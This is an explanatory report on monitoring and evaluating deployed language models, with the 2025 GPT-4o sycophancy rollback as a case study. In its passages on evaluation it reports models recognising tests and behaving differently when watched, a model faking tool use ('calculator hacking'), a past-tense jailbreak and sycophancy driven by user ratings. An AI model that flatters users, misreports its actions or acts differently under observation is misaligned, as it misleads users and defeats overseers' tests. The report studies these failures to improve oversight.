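# Governance measures on deployed language models: case studies and evidence of their effects

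## What it means to govern a language model already in use

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and offer them to the public as chatbots. Hospitals, banks, shops and government offices also build them into their own services. Once people rely on such a system, its owners or a regulator sometimes discover that it does something harmful, and they have to change it while it is running. They may withdraw an update, install a filter, close accounts, set an age limit or bar the service from a country.

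Each of these is a governance intervention, meaning a deliberate measure by a developer, a deploying organisation or a public authority to change how an AI system behaves or who may use it. These interventions act on deployed systems, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines as systems in at least partial working use. Under this definition, a system being piloted with a hundred real patients is deployed, but one being tested in a laboratory with invented patients is not, however large the test.

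### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot is made up of several pieces of software, and many interventions leave the model itself unchanged. When a user logs in to an account and types a question into an app, the app combines the question with the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user normally does not see ("You are a pharmacy assistant. Do not diagnose."). A filter may check the text before it reaches the model. The filter is usually a classifier, a second model that labels text, for example as a dangerous request. The main model then writes an answer, which another classifier may check before the app displays it, perhaps with a warning or a helpline number. The software also logs the exchange. Separate classifiers for input and output are now standard on the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring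 Google's Gemini models.

| Part | What a measure can change there |
|---|---|
| Model | Retrain it, swap it for another, or restore an earlier version (a rollback) |
| System prompt | Rewrite the standing instructions, for everyone or for one conversation |
| Filters | What they look for, how readily they react, and what happens when they do |
| User accounts | Age checks, usage limits, warnings, suspensions |
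| Surrounding product | Features, notices, the tools the model may operate, the countries where it is on sale |
| Logs | What the system records, for how long, and who reads it |

Retraining a model is slow, while a change to a prompt or filter can take effect immediately. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, keeps the moderation rules and thresholds in a configuration that the deploying organisation controls. The organisation can then revise its safeguards without retraining anything, and can even replace the underlying model. But these external changes don't alter what the model has learned, so a user who gets round the filter has access to the unchanged model.

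Knowing that a company has "added a filter" also isn't enough to know what happens to the messages it checks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available input classifier that only produces scores. The application around it decides whether to allow the message, block it, pass it to a larger model, ask for clarification, log it or send it to a human reviewer. A research laboratory and the operator of a consumer chatbot may set different thresholds for the same scores.

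According to its own *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic intervenes at several of these points. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. Patterns of violations can lead to a warning or the loss of the account. During the 2024 US election, the company changed only the product, adding a banner that pointed people who asked about voting to an outside information service.

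In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted a developer's options by what they restrict: particular users, the frequency of use, the model's capabilities or features, the permitted purposes, and finally access to the model altogether. Their scheme assumes that the developer still controls access. They consider such restrictions "largely unenforceable" once anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers produced by training).

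### Who can see and change what

Because the developer trains the model, it knows what data was used, what problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, much of which outsiders never learn. It can change any part of a system that it runs itself. It sees less of how the model is used when another firm has built the product and sends requests to the model over an API, a connection between two programs. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for such firms, lets them choose whether to pass on an identifier for each end user. Without one, the developer will find it harder to trace a violation to a person.

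The deploying organisation is the one that offers the system to users, such as a hospital or shop. It knows who its users are and what they came for, and it may hear what happened to them afterwards. It can require an account, confine users to a fixed set of prompts or documents, add its own filters, and warn, slow down or suspend people. It generally cannot retrain a model it rents, and it has to keep up with the vendor's releases, which participants in NIST's workshops described as a struggle. When a developer runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it holds both roles.

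A public authority starts with the least information. It sees what companies publish, what people complain about, and what it can compel companies to hand over. *Article 91* of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. *Article 93* lets it request that a provider meet its legal obligations, reduce a systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, a vendor's newsletter, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission's AI Office can demand information, order changes and levy fines. The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems will apply later, on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to a European Parliament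 summary. An authority can therefore take a model off a market, but it depends on the company to make smaller changes such as rewriting the system prompt.

### Why testing before release cannot replace monitoring

Developers test their models extensively before release, but mostly in controlled settings. Rao and colleagues point out that those settings don't capture how a model can give different answers to the same input, or how real users approach it in far more ways than testers can think of. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which simply putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

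The most direct evidence in that review is medical. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Researchers found the errors in the second study by experiment, using a better test than the usual benchmarks, so Bengio and colleagues go a little too far when they infer from this evidence that some harms surface only in deployment.

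Tests done before a model's release don't cover changes made afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts users may send per hour but leaves the model as it was when it passed its tests. Automated agents that used to stall at the old limit become practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country.

So somebody has to keep watching, and NIST's report gives a sober account of how well people can do that. The institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 specialists from federal agencies at one, 26 outside specialists at another and 157 people at the largest. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The staff sorted what they heard, together with passages from 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring:

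- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its output is of high quality
- security: whether it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and other directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes "human flourishing"

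Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology are still at an early stage. Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do about anomalies. They lacked reliable reference answers for judging a live system's output, and they worried that closer monitoring would invade users' privacy. The report is based on practitioners' views and a literature search that ended in June 2025. It did not test any methods, so it does not show which existing tools work.

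### The intervention cycle

An intervention is part of a cycle: somebody detects a problem, somebody with authority decides what to do, engineers or officials do it, somebody measures the result, and the intervention is then kept, changed or removed. O'Brien and colleagues borrowed a similar cycle from cybersecurity and added a preparation stage at the start, in which the company sets the triggers for action, settles who may decide, and arranges a fallback for customers who depend on the service. In their scenario, the company brings back the hourly limit, exempts customers such as emergency services, and lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further controls. It never measures whether the limit itself reduced the misuse, a step that a company can easily skip once the headlines have stopped.

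*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information used for detection: data on how firms integrate and use a model, data on use within each application, and data on impacts and incidents. Companies hold most of the first two, but the third often comes from outside them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 incidents from a public database of AI failures between 2020 and 2026. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5%), while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases brought the rest to light. Some form of recall, suspension or removal followed in 57.5% of the incidents, mostly in reaction to harm.

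These figures have several limitations. The database covers many kinds of AI systems, and it rarely includes faults that a company catches and quietly repairs, so the 5% probably understates internal detection. The figure for recalls comes from automated keyword searches of incident reports. Mumtaz and colleagues also found signs of the monitoring that EU law requires in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents, against 5.3% of the others. They warn that better-run organisations may account for part of the gap. Some of the gap also follows from their coding scheme, which counts the way an incident came to light as one of the signs of monitoring.

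Deciding how to respond to a problem can be as hard as detecting it. One participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A hospital may see a dangerous answer but be unable to retrain the model, while the developer, who can retrain it, may never see the answer.

### Four results that pass for success

When a company or regulator reports that a measure succeeded, it may mean that somebody adopted the measure, that the people responsible complied with it, that the system's behaviour changed, or that harm to people fell. Each of these can be true without the next being true.

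A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website and in its phone app that sometimes tells customers two medicines are safe together when they are not. A newspaper finds out, and the chain announces that the chatbot must refer every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. The chain has now adopted a measure, but a month later only the website team has installed a filter to carry it out. Because the app still has no filter, the chain is not complying with its own announcement. Real AI companies have also fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, according to a study cited by Bengio and colleagues.

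Suppose the app team catches up, so both channels now run the filter and an inspector would find nothing to object to. The filter works from a list of official drug names, but customers write brand names, misspell them, or ask about "my blood pressure pill and the stuff for my back". The chatbot answers these customers as it did before the filter. Somebody would have to read the production traffic (users' real conversations with the system) or pose as a customer to notice this.

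The chain replaces the list with a proper classifier, and unsafe answers fall from 40 in every thousand such questions to 2, but customers may be no safer. At eleven at night no pharmacist is on duty, so some customers ask a different chatbot and others guess. The new classifier may also block a safe and useful answer, such as the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and lead somebody to take too much. Or perhaps hardly anyone ever acted on the bad advice, so there was little harm to remove. The chain cannot tell whether customers are safer from its logs, which end when the customer closes the window, but it might be able to tell from calls to poison centres or hospital records.

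Most of the available evidence does not reach this last level. Mumtaz and colleagues counted recalls as actions taken, regardless of their results. NIST's categories extend to the system's behaviour, but Rao and colleagues limited their report to the system and the components around it and left out indicators for society at large. Even their category of large-scale impacts concerns properties of the system. Bengio and colleagues also say there is limited evidence that risk-management practices work in the real world.

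Harm can also fall when the measure has done nothing. If the newspaper story alone made the pharmacy's customers more careful, poisonings would drop in the month after the announcement even if nobody had switched the filter on. Before crediting the rule, the chain would have to estimate how many poisonings there would have been without it.

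## How to tell whether an intervention worked

An intervention's counterfactual is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every claim that a filter or a ban worked relies on an explicit or implicit estimate of it. Evaluators also have to measure what did happen, which is hard when a harmful reply appears once in a thousand conversations and another model does the counting.

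### Before and after

The simplest method is to compare the rate of harm before and after the intervention. The difference equals the intervention's effect only if nothing else would have changed the rate, which is rarely safe to assume for a chatbot with many users.

Suppose the pharmacy chain receives 60 complaints about its chatbot in January, 50 in February and 40 in March. It installs a filter on 1 April and receives 30 complaints that month. Complaints were already falling by ten a month, so 30 is what we would expect in April without the filter. Someone who compared only March and April would credit the filter with a 25% fall.

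Regression to the mean can make a useless intervention look effective, and it is easy to miss. If complaints average 40 a month, some months will be much worse by chance, and the month after a very bad one will usually be closer to average whatever the company does. A company that adds a filter after a month with 60 complaints can expect about 40 the next month, even if the filter does nothing. Mumtaz and colleagues found that companies mostly recall or suspend systems in reaction to harm, so this error may distort much of the public record.

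Other things change at the same time as an intervention. A company under criticism may rewrite the system prompt, swap the model and add a warning in the same week. Even without a scandal, a chatbot's behaviour drifts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI models in use between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those months, which may explain some of the drift. Whatever the cause, a before-and-after comparison would mix this drift with the effect of the intervention.

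### A/B tests

An A/B test gives the new version of a product to a randomly chosen group of users and leaves the others on the old one. Both groups experience the same news and season, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the new version.

A trial in Colorado shows how much the control group matters. The state's labour department tried a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts of benefit claims. Results with the tool looked better than the department's past figures, and staff liked it, so a before-and-after comparison and a satisfaction survey would have supported adopting it. But *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that the randomised trial did not find the time saving it was designed to test. Ho and Martin worked on the trial.

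Ho and colleagues classify seven evaluation methods and credit only "pilot testing and RCTs" (randomised controlled trials) with measuring cause and effect. This slightly overrates pilots, because a pilot with no control group is just a before-and-after comparison.

An A/B test can still mislead, most often because it records the wrong outcome. Companies often track ratings and return visits, and a chatbot that flatters people can do well on both. This is roughly how OpenAI's A/B tests came to favour a ChatGPT update that the company soon withdrew. A test can also be too small to detect rare harms. If one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm in a month, a month-long test with 50,000 people on each version would see half a case per group on average, so finding no difference would be almost no evidence that the versions are equally safe. A short test will also miss users who take a few weeks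 to get around a new filter.

Only the company that runs a product can randomly assign its users to have a safeguard or go without it, and some people will object to withholding the safeguard from half of them. A staged release partly answers this objection. The company turns the safeguard on for a random tenth of accounts, then for more, and compares accounts with and without it until every account has it.

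### Difference-in-differences

A regulator usually can't randomise, because a national ban applies to the whole nation at once. It can look for a similar group that the measure did not touch. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the affected group (A) and subtracts the change in the unaffected group (B) over the same period:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose the pharmacy chain installs its filter on the northern chatbot in May, leaves the southern chatbot unchanged, and then counts unsafe answers per 10,000 questions.

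| Region | April | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (filter) | 40 | 22 | −18 |
| South (no filter) | 36 | 30 | −6 |

The estimate is (22 − 40) − (30 − 36) = −12. Unsafe answers fell by 18 where the filter was used, but they also fell by 6 in the south without it, perhaps because the vendor improved the underlying model, so we attribute 12 of the 18 to the filter.

This method works only if, without the filter, the north would have changed in the same way as the south, an assumption statisticians call parallel trends. The chain can check whether the two regions moved together in earlier months, but not whether they would have done so in May and June without the filter. If a northern newspaper warned its readers about the chatbot in May, the chain would mistake the warning's effect for the filter's.

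The result also depends on the starting levels. Suppose the product with the intervention has 100 incidents a month, the comparison product has 10, and both halve for reasons unrelated to the intervention. The formula gives −50 − (−5) = −45, which looks like a large effect even though the intervention did nothing. Comparing percentage changes would have given zero. An analyst should choose between absolute and percentage changes before seeing the result.

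### Synthetic control

When no single unaffected group is similar enough to the affected group, researchers can use a synthetic control for comparison. This is a weighted mix of several unaffected groups, built to match the affected group before the intervention.

A hypothetical country bars minors from a chatbot and wants to know whether the ban reduced calls to its youth helpline. For three years before the ban, its call rate closely tracks a weighted average of two neighbours' rates, with 60% weight on the first and 40% on the second. After the ban, the neighbours record 25 and 20 calls per 100,000 teenagers, so the predicted rate without the ban is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 20 = 23. The country records 18, so the estimated effect is five fewer calls per 100,000 teenagers.

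The method needs a long run of earlier data, because almost any trend can be matched by luck over only a few months. It also needs neighbours that the ban did not affect. The usual check is to repeat the calculation as if each neighbour had introduced the ban. If several neighbours also show gaps of five calls, the original gap is not evidence that the ban had an effect. With ten comparison countries, the country with the ban would have the biggest gap one time in eleven by chance alone, so even a good result from a single national ban is fairly weak evidence. Economists have used comparisons with unaffected places to estimate the effects of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, and the same caution applies to those estimates.

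### Test accounts and the rule of three

All these comparisons require a measured rate, which outsiders may have to obtain by posing as customers. In a test-account audit, testers open ordinary accounts, send prepared messages and record the replies. They don't need the company's cooperation, and they test the whole product, including its filters and system prompt.

Sending the messages through the API would be quicker, but *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that API scores do not reliably match what the chatbot does. For that study, researchers automated the collection of replies from live chatbots, sending at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' systems. They warn that a platform's terms of service may forbid such automation, even for research.

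The pace matters because it takes many tests to show that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Three hundred tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, or 60 hours at 150 queries per three hours. On a service with ten million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures a day.

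Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same arithmetic to samples of 100,000 conversations. Such a sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure if the true rate is about 0.003%. The arithmetic works only if the tests are independent, so ten questions in thirty wordings each do not count as 300 tests. The bound also covers only the kind of message the testers sent.

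### Why hard tests don't give everyday rates

Testers prefer tricky questions because easy ones seldom produce failures. But the everyday failure rate depends on how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's real questions are tricky, and the chatbot fails on 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.40%. The chain then retrains the model, which lowers the failure rate on tricky questions to 15% but raises it on the rest to 0.3%. A test made up only of tricky questions would show that the failure rate had halved, even though the overall rate had risen to about 0.45%.

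OpenAI has found that such tests can be poor predictors of real use. Its "Challenging Prompts" are real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Results on the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them (54%), about as well as chance. Regression to the mean may be part of the reason, because prompts chosen for an old model's failures will tend to make the next model look better.

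The researchers' alternative got 12 of the 13 right. They took random recent conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. This changes the model while keeping the users' side fixed. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, by a factor of 21. The researchers blame most of their large errors on differences between their test set-up and the live service.

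Hard tests are still useful for finding rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a random sample of one million, so testers have to search for it deliberately. Finding it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

### Graded samples of production traffic

A company can also take a random sample of its production traffic and have people, or a second model, grade each conversation. This measures how often users encounter a harm, provided the sample covers all traffic. Williams and colleagues had to leave out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people who misuse the model prefer temporary chats, misuse is more common overall than in the sample.

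The grader makes mistakes as well. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly passes. One minus the specificity is the false positive rate. The conversations it flags are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

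true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8% flags 0.30% of conversations before an intervention and 0.25% afterwards. The flag rate has fallen by only a sixth, but the true rate of harmful conversations has halved, from about 0.125% to 0.063%. The difference arises because the grader raises about 200 false alarms in every 100,000 conversations, with or without the intervention. Only about 100 of the 300 flags before the intervention were therefore real, and since the grader misses a fifth of harmful conversations, they represent about 125. Afterwards, about 50 of the 250 flags were real, representing about 63 harmful conversations.

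That conclusion depends heavily on the specificity. Here is the same fall in flags, from 0.30% to 0.25%, under three slightly different values:

| Specificity | True rate before | True rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.75% | 0.063% | 0% | 100% |
| 99.8% | 0.125% | 0.063% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.250% | 0.188% | 25% |

Sensitivity cancels out of the percentage fall if it stays the same before and after the intervention, but specificity does not. To estimate a specificity of 99.8% to within 0.05 percentage points, a company would need people to label roughly 30,000 harmless conversations. Researchers often have far fewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked GPT-5.4's judgements of whether two reviewers' comments were similar against 164 labelled pairs and found a specificity of 96.8%. A grader with that specificity could not measure a harm this rare, because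 the correction turns any flagged rate below 3.2% into zero or less.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If each sample contains 100,000 conversations, the drop from 300 flags to 250 has a 95% margin of error of about 46, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 4 flags to 96.

If a grader misses most failures, a flagged rate near zero is almost no evidence that the true rate is low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI grader of working transaction agents caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The correction doesn't solve this problem, because its result becomes unstable when the grader is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. An intervention can also change the grader's error rates. If retraining makes a model's bad advice more polite, the grader may miss more of it, and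 the corrected rate will fall even though the advice is just as bad.

### Incident counts without a denominator

Newspapers and public databases report the number of incidents. Calculating a rate also requires the amount of use, which companies seldom publish in enough detail. If incidents rise from 20 to 30 while conversations grow from 10 million to 30 million, the rate falls by half, from 2 incidents per million conversations to 1.

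The number of reports can also change when the faults don't. A new "report this answer" button produces more reports of the same faults, and a lawsuit prompts journalists to look for similar cases. Interest can fade just as quickly, and then a company's record improves without any work on its part. Incident reports are good evidence of how a failure happened and how much damage it did. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the main obstacles and report that practitioners in NIST's workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on incident monitoring.

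### Displacement

Even an accurate rate for one product can mislead if the intervention caused displacement, which is the movement of a harmful or restricted use to another product, account or route. For example, the company's own figures improve when a banned user opens a second account, a teenager switches to a chatbot with no age check, or a fraudster downloads an open model.

Displacement can also badly distort a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 requests a day for help with fraud. One starts blocking 30 of them, and all 30 users take their requests to the other. The first chatbot falls to 70 requests and the second rises to 130, so the formula gives −30 − 30 = −60. The true effect on fraud requests is zero, since the total is still 200. The formula counts each displaced request twice, once as a drop at the first chatbot and once as a rise at the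 second.

To detect displacement of misuse to other products, an evaluator has to measure the places where users might go, or measure the final harm, such as money lost to fraud. No single company can see all of the alternatives. If the second product is slower or less capable, or if half of the users give up before switching, the intervention will still reduce total harm, but by less than the company measures on its own product.

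### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It scored their answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors.

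The standard tests that companies run are even easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of items in each group of ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. OpenAI states that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The best evidence is experimental. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal processing so that it voiced less suspicion of being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

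Other findings are weaker or point the other way. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not think that suspicion systematically influenced the outcomes. In one episode the model guessed that it was in a simulation where refusing might be correct, then acted unsafely anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, found that telling GPT-5.2 agents who was observing them changed their vocabulary and message length. These changes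 in style don't show that observation made the agents any safer.

Retraining a model may teach it to recognise the test, which would improve its score without changing its behaviour with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recounts that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. More realistic tests are harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of them as tests, about the same share as for live traffic.

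### Who should do the measuring

The companies hold the logs, can randomise which users get an intervention and can read a model's full reasoning, but they also have a stake in the result. Outsiders are independent but mostly have to rely on test accounts, leaked documents and whatever the companies publish.

Ho and colleagues argue that independent evaluators should assess a system for as long as it is in use. They would match the effort to the stakes: routine performance measures for every system, continuing quality checks for systems that agencies buy, and randomised trials for the most consequential systems. An agency can also keep a random share of cases free of AI assistance so it always has a control group.

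The US Department of Homeland Security chose its own measures for a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo, and reported that the system was "over target" on all of them, from uptime to the value of drugs seized. None of the measures covered accuracy or false positives. A law school almost signed a contract that forbade any "test or review" of an AI product, but late negotiations removed the clause.

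Outsiders can use WildChat as a partial substitute for the logs. It is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had newer models answer a sample of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's private data. Estimates from the public data were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. They were far less accurate for failures involving agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks.

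An estimate that may be off by a factor of three can distinguish rare failures from common ones, but it is too imprecise to show that a safeguard halved a harm. In related tests by Williams and colleagues, comparisons based on WildChat identified the better-behaved of two models only 63.9% of the time. Only OpenAI could check the substitute's accuracy, because doing so required its private logs.

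Belli (2026) concludes from the history of social media, in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, that researchers need a legal right to companies' data. Social media companies provided data voluntarily and then took it away. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising in 2021, Twitter began charging academics for data in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle monitoring tool in 2024. Belli, a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, thinks chatbots are harder to audit than social media because only the user and the company see a conversation. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, an AI safety law, still rely mainly on companies to assess themselves.

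Privacy is the strongest objection to opening the logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), researchers at Stanford scanned 17,930 conversational turns and found no direct identifiers. The text still contained indirect clues such as schools, employers and the first names of relatives, so the researchers kept verbatim transcripts within the team. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six developers' policies, also warns that removing personal data leaves context that can identify a person.

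This is a good argument against handing out transcripts, but a weaker one against independent measurement. An outside body could choose the sample and the grader, have the company run the grader on its own machines, and receive only counts and error rates. It would still need the power to check that the company had drawn the sample from all of its traffic.

Cost is a harder problem. Ho and colleagues note that the US Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. A federal office that had completed over 120 evaluations across government since 2015 no longer exists. Ho and colleagues respond to the complaint that evaluation slows innovation by arguing that it rewards products that work and may make improvement cheaper. That is plausible, though they give no figures. In the meantime, somebody has to pay for the labelling and the trials, and an auditor paid by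 the company is less independent than one paid with public money.

The EU is about to try a version of guaranteed access for researchers. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). From January 2027, OpenAI will face independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request data to judge whether its measures against systemic risks are adequate, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. If they cover only search, researchers will be able to study which websites ChatGPT cites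 but not how it answers someone in distress.

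## Withdrawing a faulty update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then restored an earlier version within days. The rollback is unusually well documented because the company published a long account of its mistakes and reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

The fault was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic chatbot praises weak work, agrees with false statements, and may abandon a correct answer because the user insists it is wrong.

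### Five days in April

The dates come mainly from the company's own post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday night |
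| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback for free users, with paid users to follow |

The last entry comes from a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The rollback took a day because engineers were trying not to destabilise the service, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

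Users had complained immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

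### How ratings probably fed the flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The trained model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8 if accuracy has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6 if the two scores count equally.

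The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including the use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries more bluntly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not describe retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

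### Why the checks failed

The offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that flattered well-meaning users could pass them. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was already researching related problems and its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

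A version known internally as HH did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. But OpenAI was judging the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of ratings it had used to train it. If users gave higher ratings to flattering answers, this would have skewed both the training and the test. OpenAI could have caught the problem by having someone grade a sample of conversations from both test groups for sycophancy.

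Users don't always prefer more flattery, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) randomly gave some participants a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. Participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot. HH differed from the other candidates in several ways, so its win doesn't show that users liked the flattery itself.

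The last check was a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI described a vaguer warning, saying that some testers felt the model was "slightly" off but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, managers launched HH because its numbers were good.

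### What the rollback could and could not show

A rollback can stop a fault before anyone understands it. If the fault disappears when the old version returns, that is fairly good evidence that the update caused it. But OpenAI removed the new reward signal, the memory changes and the fresher data all at once, so the rollback could not show which of them caused the fault. The company had also changed the system prompt the night before, and it published no figures that separate the effect of that change from the effect of the rollback.

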